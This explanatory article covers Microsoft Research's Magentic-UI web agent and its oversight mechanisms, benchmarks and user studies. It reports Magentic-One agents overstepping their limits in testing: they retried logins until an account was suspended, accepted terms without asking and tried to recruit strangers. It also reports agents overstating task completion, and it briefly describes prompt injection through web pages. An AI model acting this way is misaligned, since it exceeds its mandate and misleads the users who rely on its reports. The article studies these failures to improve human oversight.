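# Magentic-UI: Microsoft Research's web agent that works with its user

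## What is Magentic-UI, and why does it keep the user involved?

Magentic-UI is an open-source web agent from AI Frontiers, a Microsoft Research lab. An agent here is a large language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. For example, it can place an order on a restaurant's website instead of just recommending the restaurant, as a chatbot would. A web agent works mostly in a browser. It loads and reads a page, clicks a link or fills in a field, checks the result and chooses its next step, until it judges the task finished.

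Magentic-UI is a human-in-the-loop web agent, which means a person can guide, approve or correct it while it works. Many developers of web agents aim instead for systems that work alone from request to answer. The screen shows the agent's messages on the left and its live browser on the right, and the user can step in on either side. Someone booking a shuttle to work might correct the link in the agent's plan, pick a different seat by hand and approve the booking, while the agent does the clicking in between. The system has six mechanisms for sharing work: co-planning, co-tasking, action guards, answer verification, memory and multitasking.

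Microsoft released Magentic-UI's code on 19 May 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. The announcement, Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* (2025), presented the system as a research prototype for studying how people can oversee agents. A full description, *Magentic-UI* by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), followed on 29 July and covers the design and four evaluations of it. In 2026, Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* introduced MagenticLite, a successor for smaller models.

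### From Magentic-One to a team that includes the user

Six months before Magentic-UI, Microsoft Research published Magentic-One, a fully autonomous system in which the user types a request and waits (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). Its five agents are a lead agent, called the Orchestrator, and four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it.

Magentic-One's Orchestrator keeps two ledgers. The task ledger holds the facts it has, the facts it still needs, educated guesses and a plan. Before every move, the Orchestrator answers five questions in the progress ledger: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once it passes two, the Orchestrator works out what went wrong, rewrites the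 plan and restarts the team. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler lead agent that only picked which agent acted next, performance fell by 31%.

Fourney and colleagues tested the team of agents on GAIA, a benchmark of 465 questions that call for browsing, file reading and code. The team's best version answered 38% of the test questions correctly, against 92% for people. One task could take tens of minutes and cost several US dollars in calls to the language model. They already suspected that a person could reduce both by helping agents that were stuck.

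In testing, the agents also did things that nobody had asked them to do. Once, when a misconfiguration kept them from logging in to a test website, they kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then attempted to reset the password. They accepted cookie notices and terms of service without consulting anyone. In a handful of cases they tried to recruit people to help them by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors and, once, drafting a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the tools or accounts, or because a human observer stopped them. Fourney and colleagues concluded that agents need the fewest possible privileges and "maximum oversight", and that a system should pause for human input before a costly or irreversible action.

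Magentic-UI takes up that recommendation. It keeps the lead agent and its specialists, and adds the user to the team. Mozannar and colleagues list these members:

- The Orchestrator agrees a plan with the user, assigns each step and decides when a step is done.
- WebSurfer operates the browser, and can take several actions for each request it receives.
- Coder writes Python or shell code and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it away from the rest of the user's computer.
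- FileSurfer finds files, converts them into a readable format and answers questions about them.
- UserProxy stands for the user, so that whatever the person types reaches the team as a message from one of its members.
- Optional further agents give the team outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting such tools to language models.

The Orchestrator chooses among the team members, including the user, by reading a short description of each. According to the user's description, they share WebSurfer's browser, cannot write or run code, and can clarify the task or solve a CAPTCHA, but the Orchestrator should ask them for help only after the other agents have done their best. The Orchestrator can therefore hand a step to the user much as it hands one to Coder.

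Magentic-UI also uses the plan differently from Magentic-One, where it was a hint that the agents did not have to follow exactly. The plan is now a list of steps that the user can read and edit, and execution does not start until the user accepts it.

### The case for a person in the loop

Mozannar and colleagues begin with the shortcomings of agents in early 2025, which were worse than people at browsing, operating a computer, developing software and doing research. A user who handed over a whole task would often get a wrong result, but an imperfect agent might still be useful if a person steered it. That help matters less as agents fail less often, and agents were improving quickly even as the team wrote. The best entry on GAIA's public leaderboard scored about 41% in October 2024, and the best one that Mozannar and colleagues listed in July 2025 scored 80%.

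They also worry about misread intentions and manipulation. An agent may work competently on the wrong task, and spend money or expose private data along the way. It may also end up serving someone else, because a web page can contain a prompt injection, which is text meant to make the agent follow instructions its user never gave. A stronger model will probably guess better at what a vague request means and be tricked less often, but that only partly removes these dangers. The request will still be missing information, and an agent with wider powers can do more damage when an attack succeeds.

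Finally, Mozannar and colleagues believe that people will remain essential in the long run, even when agents are capable and reliable. They think people will be needed to preserve human agency, resolve ambiguities that nobody foresaw and guide agents as the world changes, though they present no data for this. For example, if a shop has run out of a product, even a perfect assistant may not know whether its user would accept a substitute.

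This long-run claim, though, mainly supports asking users about decisions that are properly theirs, such as choosing a substitute or approving a payment. Agents would still need to consult users on those decisions even if they became reliable. The claim gives little reason to have users watch each click or recheck a calculation, since reliable agents would need less checking, and much of the supervision that Magentic-UI allows for is of this sort.

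### Twelve challenges in communication

A person can only steer an agent if each side can tell what the other means. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, December 2024), by seven researchers at Microsoft and one at the Allen Institute for AI, starts from "common ground", a concept from the psychology of conversation. Common ground is the shared knowledge and assumptions that let two people understand each other. For a user and an agent, the paper uses the term to mean practical agreement on the goal and how to reach it, without suggesting that the agent understands as a person does.

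Such agreement was fairly easy with older assistants, because they matched a request like "set an alarm for 8 am" to one of a fixed set of skills. Language-model agents accept loosely worded goals that may take dozens of steps, and they can respond differently to the same request on different days. They also act through tools, so a misunderstanding can lead to an unwanted purchase or a deleted file. Bansal and colleagues identify twelve challenges, labelled U for information the user must convey to the agent, A for information the agent must convey to the user, and X for difficulties that affect all their communication.

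| Challenge | The question | Magentic-UI's approach, where the July 2025 report names one |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | What is the goal? | A plan that user and agent share and edit |
| U2 | Which preferences must the agent respect? | |
| U3 | What should it do differently next time? | |
| A1 | What is the agent able to do? | |
| A2 | What is it about to do? | Action guards and notifications |
| A3 | What is it doing now? | Action history and progress bar |
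| A4 | Has it caused side effects? | |
| A5 | Has it reached the goal? | Status indicators and answer verification |
| X1 | How can the user verify its behaviour? | Answer verification |
| X2 | How can it behave consistently? | |
| X3 | How much detail should it give? | |
| X4 | Which past interactions should it draw on? | |

When Microsoft Research released the system, it described it as a way to study all twelve questions in a realistic setting. Mozannar and colleagues' own review of progress covers only U1, A2, A3, A5 and X1. The system's memory, a gallery of saved plans, is also relevant to U3, but they left it out of their user study because the study was too short to test it.

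Progress on one challenge can make another worse. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a person's social media accounts and reports every draft and schedule change. Among so many notices, the user misses the one about a post that the agent has moved to the same time as a sensitive industry event. The agent kept its user informed, as A2 and A3 require, but overwhelmed them, which is the problem in X3. Telling the user too little can also cause harm. In another of their examples, an agent deletes old files to clear space on a server, and the user finds out afterwards that critical project documents were among them.

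### Do people and AI work better together?

There is evidence that adding a person to an AI system can make results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The effect sizes are expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation.

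On the outcomes measured, the combinations did better on average than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). They did worse than whichever of the two partners was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The combination of people and AI did better than either alone when people were stronger at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They cite a study in which people used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify images of birds, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%.

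In 2025, people still far outscored Magentic-One on GAIA, and human-AI combinations tended to gain when the human was better than the AI. If that pattern carries over to Magentic-UI, keeping the user involved should help while people are better at the task, but the user's corrections will start to do harm on tasks where the agent has become better than the user.

It may not fully apply to Magentic-UI. In more than 95% of the systems in the sample, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and most of the tasks were choices among fixed options. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the job in advance, which is closer to what Magentic-UI does, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. Performance scores also leave out some benefits of oversight, such as a user being able to stop an unwanted payment.

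The problem remains with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather and code experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. Results were better where the human and AI handled different parts of the task. That is encouraging for a system that divides work into steps and assigns them, but it is a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

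Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that human-AI teams have a poor record, which they blame on overreliance (accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong) and its opposite, underreliance. But they also cite randomised trials in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, made programmers more productive. They add that agents differ from the AI in most earlier studies because agents' tasks can run for hours and their actions can have irreversible effects.

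Mozannar and colleagues also think a person and an agent working together only need to do the task well enough, with less of the person's time and effort than doing it all alone. They don't have to outperform whichever of the two is better alone. But a user who must watch every step might as well do the job without the agent, so the researchers wanted ways to involve people "with minimal human cost", and their guiding principle was to interrupt the user as little as possible.

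## How does it share a task with its user?

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the system with the request "create a csv with the latest papers on computer-use from arxiv". A CSV file is a table in plain text, arXiv is an online archive of research papers, and "computer-use" refers to agents that operate a computer much as a person would. This small task goes through every stage at which Magentic-UI can involve its user.

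### Agreeing on a plan

The user types the request and can attach files or give the agents access to a folder. The Orchestrator answers simple questions directly, such as a request for synonyms of "interactive". If a request is too vague to act on, such as "book a flight", it asks a clarifying question. Otherwise it writes a plan and can search the web or look up saved plans while doing so.

A plan is a list of steps, and each step has an agent name, a title and some details. For the arXiv request, Magentic-UI produces two, paraphrased here:

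| Step | Agent name | Title | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WebSurfer | Find the latest arXiv papers on computer-use | Search by keyword and collect information on each paper |
| 2 | Coder | Turn the results into a CSV file | For each paper, give the title, authors, date, abstract and a link |

The plan appears in an editor, where the user can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps. They can also have the Orchestrator write a new plan, or type what they want changed. Here, neither the request nor the plan specifies how many papers to collect or how recent they must be, so a user might add "the 20 newest papers" to the first step. The Orchestrator updates the plan with the changes and shows it again. This continues until the user presses the "Accept" button or types "accept".

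Mozannar and colleagues expected this co-planning to save effort later, because a run can take anywhere from minutes to hours and a misunderstanding is easier to fix before the run starts. Co-planning also lets users contribute what they know. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. A clarifying question about what the request meant would not have helped, because the request was already clear.

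Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary sentences for the plan so that users could understand and edit it, and the Orchestrator could follow their edits. They could have used a Python program instead, which would have allowed much more complicated instructions.

The format is limited to steps that run one after another. It has no branches, so a user cannot add a separate path for the agents to take if arXiv returns too few papers. It has no parallel steps either, so two agents cannot search two archives at once. Mozannar and colleagues think they could extend the format to allow both. Long plans are another difficulty because they give the user more steps to review. The researchers suggest nesting steps inside larger ones, or marking the few that need the user's attention. This problem was rare in their benchmark runs, where the median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks and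 the longest had nine.

MagenticLite, the 2026 successor, plans incrementally instead. Microsoft Research chose this so the system could change course more easily during long tasks, though it presumably gives the user a less complete plan to examine at the start.

### Carrying out the plan

Once the user accepts, the Orchestrator starts at the first step and works in rounds. In each round it fills in a progress ledger with four entries: whether the current step is complete, whether the team needs a new plan, what to do next and which agent should do it, and a summary of what the team has gathered so far. It must give a reason for its answers to the first two. It then proceeds as follows:

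1. If the team needs a new plan, the Orchestrator writes one, asks the user to approve it and begins another round.
2. If the plan still holds and the current step is complete, it moves on to the next step. If there are no more steps, it writes the final answer and stops.
3. If there is still work to do, it sends the instruction to the chosen agent, waits for the result and begins another round.

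In the arXiv task, WebSurfer gets the first instruction. It opens the site, searches it and returns a list of its actions with a screenshot of the final page. If the Orchestrator then judges the first step complete, it tells Coder to make the file. Coder writes a short program and runs it, with up to three attempts to fix any errors. In the next round, the Orchestrator finds that both steps are complete and writes its answer.

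If arXiv had been unreachable, the Orchestrator would have proposed a new plan. Magentic-UI needs the user's approval for a new plan, just as it did for the first one. Magentic-One also rewrote its plan when it got stuck, but without asking anyone.

A user who accepts a plan agrees to what each step should achieve, but the agent still chooses most of the actions. WebSurfer may click, type and scroll many times to complete the single step of finding papers. If something goes wrong, it can try another approach within that step without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more than a step's description called for. A typical plan has only two steps, so the agent has a good deal of freedom, and the user needs other ways to control it.

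### Interrupting each other

In co-tasking, the user and the agents share the work while the plan is running. The interface shows each step under a banner that opens to reveal the agent's actions, and the browser view previews each action before it happens. The user can press "Pause", or click in the browser to take control of it. A notice then confirms that the user is in control and reminds them to tell the agent about any changes. For example, a user who saw WebSurfer using a poor search term could type a better one, mention it in the chat and let the agent continue.

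The agents can also interrupt the user, since the Orchestrator can give them an instruction in the third part of its loop. If arXiv showed a CAPTCHA that WebSurfer could not solve, the Orchestrator could ask the user to solve it in the shared browser. Mozannar and colleagues contrast this with Cocoa, a research tool with a similar plan editor. Cocoa's users can assign steps to themselves or to the agent, but the agent cannot hand a step to the user partway through.

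The Orchestrator follows a written description of the user, which allows it to ask them only to clarify the task or to help after the other agents have done all they can. Changing this description changes how often Magentic-UI interrupts people.

Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording by trying out the system informally, because they had no ground truth for when an interruption is right. Researchers who train a classifier to pass difficult cases to a person can check its answers against known ones and see where it needed help, but with an open-ended task it is often hard to tell even afterwards whether a question was worth asking. The team suggests comparing different wordings by testing them with simulated users, which are language models playing the person's part. Those tests could show which wording leads to more correct answers, but they would be less useful for learning how many questions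 a real person will tolerate.

The rule also works only if the Orchestrator detects that the team needs help. If WebSurfer collects the wrong papers and the Orchestrator marks the step complete, the user never gets a request for help.

### Approving risky actions

The action guard checks each action before an agent carries it out. It starts from the label the developers gave that type of action: never, always or maybe irreversible.

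The agent can scroll down a page immediately because scrolling is never irreversible, but the user has to approve file uploads, which are always irreversible. No language model is involved in either decision.

Clicking a button may be irreversible, depending on the button, so the guard sends the proposed click and the task history to a language model that acts as a judge. The judge returns only "YES" (the action needs approval) or "NO". Its instructions list making a purchase, sending an email and submitting a form as actions that need approval, so a click that makes a purchase should get a "YES". The user then accepts or denies the click. A click that only moves the focus to another part of the page should get a "NO" and go ahead.

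For actions that its examples do not cover, the judge has four questions to consider:

- Could the action have real-world consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo?
- Does it affect privacy, the integrity of data or the state of the system in a significant way?
- Could it have a significant effect on other users or anyone else outside the system?

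A single yes is enough to require approval, and if the judge is unsure, it must ask for approval too.

The instructions are less clear about creating files. They require approval for code that creates files the user has not approved, but they also list creating files among the things Coder can do without approval. On either reading, Coder should not need further approval to create the CSV file, because the user accepted a plan that included it.

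Microsoft Research wrote in its announcement that users can make the guard stricter by requiring approval for every action, down to each click. They can also choose a separate language model for the guard, according to the project's setup guide, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms (2025), an index of open-source software. The guide's sample configuration uses GPT-4o for the guard and all the other agents.

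*From Interaction to Impact*, a study of phone apps by Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), inspired the judge's instructions. With the help of 12 experts, the researchers sorted the effects of an action into ten categories, such as its impact on other users and whether someone can reverse it. Reversibility can depend on timing. Some messaging apps let people retract a message for only two minutes, and an order is easier to cancel before it ships. When two annotators labelled the same action, they chose the same reversibility category only 55.5% of the time, though they had five to choose from and might have agreed more often on a simpler question. Still, Magentic-UI's developers had to assign one label to each type of action before knowing the circumstances.

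The annotators also rated how far they would trust an agent with each action. They could let it act alone, ask to confirm the action first, or insist on doing it themselves, as they typically did for permanently deleting an account. Magentic-UI's guard cannot require users to perform an action themselves, although they can deny the action and take over the browser.

Zhang and colleagues then asked five language models to give the same ratings for 209 recorded actions. The best result matched people's ratings 58% of the time. The models often overestimated the impact of harmless actions, and one rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. Magentic-UI's judge also has an easier task, with two possible answers instead of three. But because it is instructed to ask when unsure, it will tend to make the same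 kind of mistake and request approval unnecessarily. The instruction is sensible when the alternative is an unwanted purchase, although it works against the aim of interrupting people as little as possible.

### Checking the answer

When Magentic-UI finishes the arXiv task, it summarises the papers it found, offers the CSV file for download and includes any useful links. The user can then check the result, a mechanism called answer verification. Mozannar and colleagues count it as one of six mechanisms in the body of their report, but their abstract lists only the other five.

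The user can review the trace, which records the agents' steps, explanations and screenshots, or ask a follow-up question. If the agents can answer without taking any action, as they might when asked which paper is the newest, they reply immediately. If asked for more papers, they would plan again, taking the earlier work into account.

Until this point, only the Orchestrator has judged whether each step succeeded. The user's check can catch what it missed, but looking at the answer may not be enough. A table of real papers can still leave out half of the relevant ones. To notice the omission, the user would have to see which search terms WebSurfer used and how many pages of results it read, or run the search again.

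### Saving the plan for next time

If the user expects to need a similar list again, they can press "Learn Plan". A language model then reads the full trace, including everything the user typed, and writes a new plan from it. The model is instructed to use as few steps as possible and to include any useful details, such as a page's address or a button's name. It must also leave out the final answer, so that the plan describes only how to find the information.

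Magentic-UI's memory is a collection of these plans, each stored with a description of its task. Users can view and edit them in a gallery, write their own, or download and upload them. There are several ways to use one again:

- The user can press "Run plan" in the gallery to repeat the original task.
- They can attach a plan to a new request, for example to make the same list of papers on another topic. Magentic-UI also suggests relevant plans while the user is typing.
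- They can turn on automatic retrieval. The system then describes the new task in general terms, searches for saved plans on similar topics and has a language model check whether they are relevant. It gives the Orchestrator at most one plan, as a hint for writing the new one.

In preliminary tests, Microsoft Research found that retrieving a saved plan could be about three times as fast as generating a new one. That figure doesn't include the time the agents take to carry out the plan. The user can change a retrieved plan before accepting it.

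Because the language model receives the user's messages, a correction made during one run can become part of the plan for the next. An unnoticed mistake can also end up in the plan, so it is worth checking the answer before saving it. The memory does not store personal information or general preferences. It might keep a user's favourite search terms in a plan for finding papers, but it would not apply them to an unrelated task.

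### Running several tasks at once

The user can start another task before the arXiv task finishes. Each new session gets its own team of agents, and a panel on the left lists all the sessions. A red circle means a session needs the user's input, a spinning circle means the agents are working, and a green tick means an answer is ready to review. The system regularly saves the state of each team so the user can return to a session later.

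Mozannar and colleagues see this multi-tasking as one of the main ways to make agents worthwhile, even when the agents are worse than people at the work. Starting another agent takes very little effort, and partial progress on several tasks could leave the user with less to do on each. They expect the main limit to be how many agents a person can oversee. The status indicators help show which sessions are waiting, but the red circle looks the same whether the agents want approval for a plan, an answer to a question or permission to buy something, so the user has to open the session to find out.

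Microsoft's project page lists a feature called "Sentinel Steps" for long-running monitoring tasks, such as watching for a change on a website. The system that Mozannar and colleagues described in July 2025 did not include this feature.

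## Does the user's involvement improve the results?

### How the agents do alone

In April and May 2025, Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on four benchmarks without a user, approving every action automatically. The table compares its scores with those of the best rival they listed and with the human score, where they reported one.

| Benchmark | What it asks, with an example | Magentic-UI | Best rival | People |
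|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research questions: treat a fungus's database number as an ISBN and work out its check digit | 42.5% | 80.0% | 92% |
| AssistantBench | Long web searches: find the highest-rated Daniel Craig film on Netflix that runs under 150 minutes | 27.6% | 28.3% | |
| WebVoyager | Jobs on 15 live websites: see which brand has the most hotels in Rio de Janeiro | 82.2% | 89.1% | |
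| WebGames | Browser puzzles: find the secret option in a menu to reveal a password | 45.5% | 43.1% | 95.7% |

Some tests used only part of the team. WebSurfer ran alone on WebVoyager, and on WebGames it ran with only FileSurfer and two extra browser tools.

A WebGames puzzle shows a password once the agent has solved it, so the agent can tell whether it has succeeded. Magentic-UI rewrote its plan in 53% of these puzzles, about as often as it failed. The other three benchmarks and most real requests give no such signal, so the agent has to decide when it is done.

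Web agents have improved since then. On WebArena-Verified, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 67% and 70% for two of its models. *BrowserForge* (2026) lists the agent Navigator at 78.7% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. Everyday errands are harder. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models on 153 tasks such as booking appointments and applying for jobs, and the best completed 33.3%. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.5%, in a November test of 100 everyday tasks, not all of them on the web.

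Agents are still poor at judging when they have finished. In four of the runs in *WebPageBench* (2026), agents reported completing at least 99% of their tasks, but logs of what happened on the pages confirmed only 70% to 79%. Lenient marking can hide such failures. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) retested five models on an offline version of WebVoyager that also checks whether, for example, a booking has reached the site's database. The models scored 13 to 33 percentage points lower than their published results. An agent's claim to have finished is weak evidence, so someone still has to check the result.

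### Simulated users

To measure what a user adds, Mozannar and colleagues turned 162 GAIA questions into an interactive test. A simulated user without tools commented on the plan and helped when the agents asked. If the agents finished without an answer, the simulated user gave one. The agents used GPT-4o throughout.

The researchers tried two simulated users. One was o4-mini, which outperforms GPT-4o on many tasks. The other was GPT-4o with access to the human-written plan that GAIA supplies for solving each question. These plans often contain the answer, so the researchers instructed this simulated user to give hints without revealing it.

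| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks where the agents asked for help | Requests per task, where they asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | | |
| o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o with the human-written plan | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Mozannar and colleagues took this as a sign that even light human feedback could make agents more accurate, at a fraction of the cost of people doing the tasks themselves. They called the gains a lower bound because real users can step in at any time, not only when the agents ask.

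Much of the larger gain may come from the answers in the plans. Going from 30.3% to 51.9% means about 35 more correct answers. In 18% of the tasks, or about 29, the final answer came from the simulated user. The simulated user also revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves, which is about eight more. If all 37 of those answers were right, and the agents would have failed all those tasks alone, they would account for the entire gain. The true share is probably smaller, but the published results do not include it.

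The o4-mini user had no written solution to leak. However, the agents might have gained as much from running on o4-mini themselves. With o4-mini and no user, they scored 42.5% on GAIA's test questions in the ordinary benchmark. The comparison is rough because those questions were different, but the experiment cannot separate the benefit of having a user from the benefit of adding a better model.

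The claim about the user's time is also untested, since nobody measured how long a person would take to do the simulated user's job. That job included reviewing plans as well as answering requests for help, and a real user would have to read each plan before accepting it.

The gains could also be smaller with real people. A real user can step in more freely, but may also skim the plan, give bad advice or know no more than the agents do. The second simulated user had a worked solution to every question. That matters because, in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did best when the person was the stronger partner.

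### Twelve people with three tasks each

Mozannar and colleagues then gave 12 people an hour each with Magentic-UI. All of them were familiar with AI agents, but none had used this one. After a demonstration and a practice task, they ran three tasks at the same time:

- Order a Hawaiian pizza from TangleTown.
- Find all the appetisers with tuna on the recipe site JustOneCookbook and save them to an alphabetised CSV file.
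- Work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if they visited four times in a year.

The 12 participants rated the system 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Nine found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently. The researchers suggest that people may not need much help with web tasks, or that the format does not suit frequent use.

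Seven participants edited the plan before the agents started, usually to add a personal preference. One called co-planning their favourite part of the interface from a safety point of view. But five found the plans wordy or said that individual steps contained too much, and three were disappointed that the system had not followed their changes.

Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Two others thought the number of approval requests was about right, and two preferred more than were strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves. Four wanted to be able to suggest a different action as well as accept or reject the proposed one.

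People were much happier to be asked about what they wanted. Five asked for more of these questions when a task was vague, such as what their budget was or whether they were vegan. This suggests that minimizing interruptions is too simple a goal, because participants objected to some interruptions but wanted more of this kind.

Delays were the main complaint, raised by eight participants. Many wanted to let the agents work in the background and come back later. One said that "watching what it's doing the whole time" would defeat the purpose. The final check matters more when users are away, because they cannot catch mistakes as they happen.

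### Whether the answers were right

Mozannar and colleagues did not report how many of the participants' tasks ended correctly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives those figures. They seem to come from the same sessions, because the tasks match and the same remarks appear under the same participant numbers.

One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers. Overall, just over half of the completed attempts were wrong, excluding 11 attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The researchers also marked generously and accepted the agents' default choices unless the participant had specified something different.

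In the failed pizza order, the participant wanted to add garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, although the heading was visible on screen.

In the aquarium question, the saving is the cost of four days' tickets for the family minus the cost of the passes. The agents often could not find the youth ticket price, and in six attempts they estimated it. A $5 error in one ticket price changes the saving by $20 over four visits. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three got the correct answer.

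Even the right page gave more than one possible answer, because the aquarium charged different prices on different days. The three participants who noticed disagreed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The agent also had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State, since residents pay a different price. It assumed they did not. Only two participants found out, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

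The agent's assumption about residency seems to have depended on the website's layout. The aquarium's site requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and Magentic-UI consistently treated the user there as a non-resident. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed the user was a resident. The user had not said whether they were a resident. Co-planning gave participants little chance to correct this, because the choice only came up once the agent had reached the ticket page.

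They were also unlikely to catch it afterwards. Four participants focused on the final result instead of the trace, and four looked further only when something seemed wrong. A saving based on an estimated ticket price looks as plausible as one based on the real price. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the participants improved or worsened the agents' results. Even with every oversight mechanism available, users still got many wrong answers.

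### Three ways to show the agents' work

Nine of the 12 participants in the first study found the agents' reasoning, screenshots or plans too long or repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter summaries of the trace and tested them with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in that study.

The participants imagined returning to a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The tasks came from AssistantBench, and the answers came from real runs of Magentic-UI. Each design had three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer.

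| Design | What it shows | Success on wrong answers | Success on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agents' main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Citation | A written justification, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agents' assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

In the aquarium task, the specification might list the assumption that the family does not live in Washington, which a flowchart of the agents' actions could easily omit. Participants did best with the specification and ranked it highest on average, but they took the longest with it.

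These figures are only tentative evidence of which design is best. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 successes out of 23 judgements, and each design had its own tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. On some tasks, participants could also succeed by answering that they had too little information to decide.

The participants' comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. Six participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agents' process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they might have done the same. A tidy summary can encourage this kind of overreliance, because the steps can look sensible even when an agent made a mistake in one of them, such as reading the wrong price on the right page.

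But because the specification left out the process, participants found it hard to relate to what the agents had done. They went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Of the eight people asked which display would best help them check an answer, most ranked the full trace or the specification near the top. They liked the full trace less than the summaries overall, but valued its detail.

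### A controlled test

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Requirements had a green tick if the agents had met them, a red cross if the evidence contradicted them, and a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether they had been met.

Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this display and four with a copy of Magentic-UI's standard one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers varied the order and which tasks went with which display, which made this a fairer comparison than the second study. The agents ran on GPT-5, and participants had about five minutes per task and could use a browser freely.

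| Measure | Standard display | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Accuracy with the two displays differed by two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24. They also rejected two right answers with the standard display and none with the new one.

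Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, a medium-sized effect, but the uncertainty interval includes zero. The clearest change was unwelcome, because participants' confidence in their judgement rose more with the new display when they missed an error than when they caught one. The interval for this result barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks.

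The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers made the checklists and highlights by hand, based on the agents' own record of their work. If the agents wrongly recorded that they had met a requirement, the new display gave that requirement a green tick. One participant said they felt the results were correct because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them. An independent check of each requirement might have caught more errors, but the study did not test one. Software that produced the checklists automatically could also add its own mistakes.

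All the participants in these three studies worked for a large technology firm and had experience with agents, so they may have been better at checking than most people. They were also told to look for mistakes in the answers. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life.

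## Does it prevent harm, and how does it compare with other forms of oversight?

People who miss wrong answers can also miss harmful actions, so Magentic-UI limits what its agents can access in addition to relying on its user.

### Isolating the agents

The agents run in Docker containers, a type of sandbox with access only to what the user shares. WebSurfer also opens a fresh browser, without the user's history or logged-in accounts. If a malicious page contained instructions to read the user's email, WebSurfer would reach only a login page.

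Users can also list the websites that WebSurfer may visit without asking. Before visiting any other site, it has to ask the user and give the address, the page's title and its reason for visiting.

These limits are weaker when a task requires the user to log in, because the agents can act in any account the user opens in WebSurfer's browser. Mozannar and colleagues warn that if the user were already logged in to Google, the agents might grant a malicious site access to that account. They advise people not to log in to websites through the agents, but following that advice would rule out tasks such as sorting email.

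Another gap is that Magentic-UI sends screenshots of the browser, including anything the user has typed into a page, to the company that provides the language model, although it keeps chat histories and logs on the user's computer.

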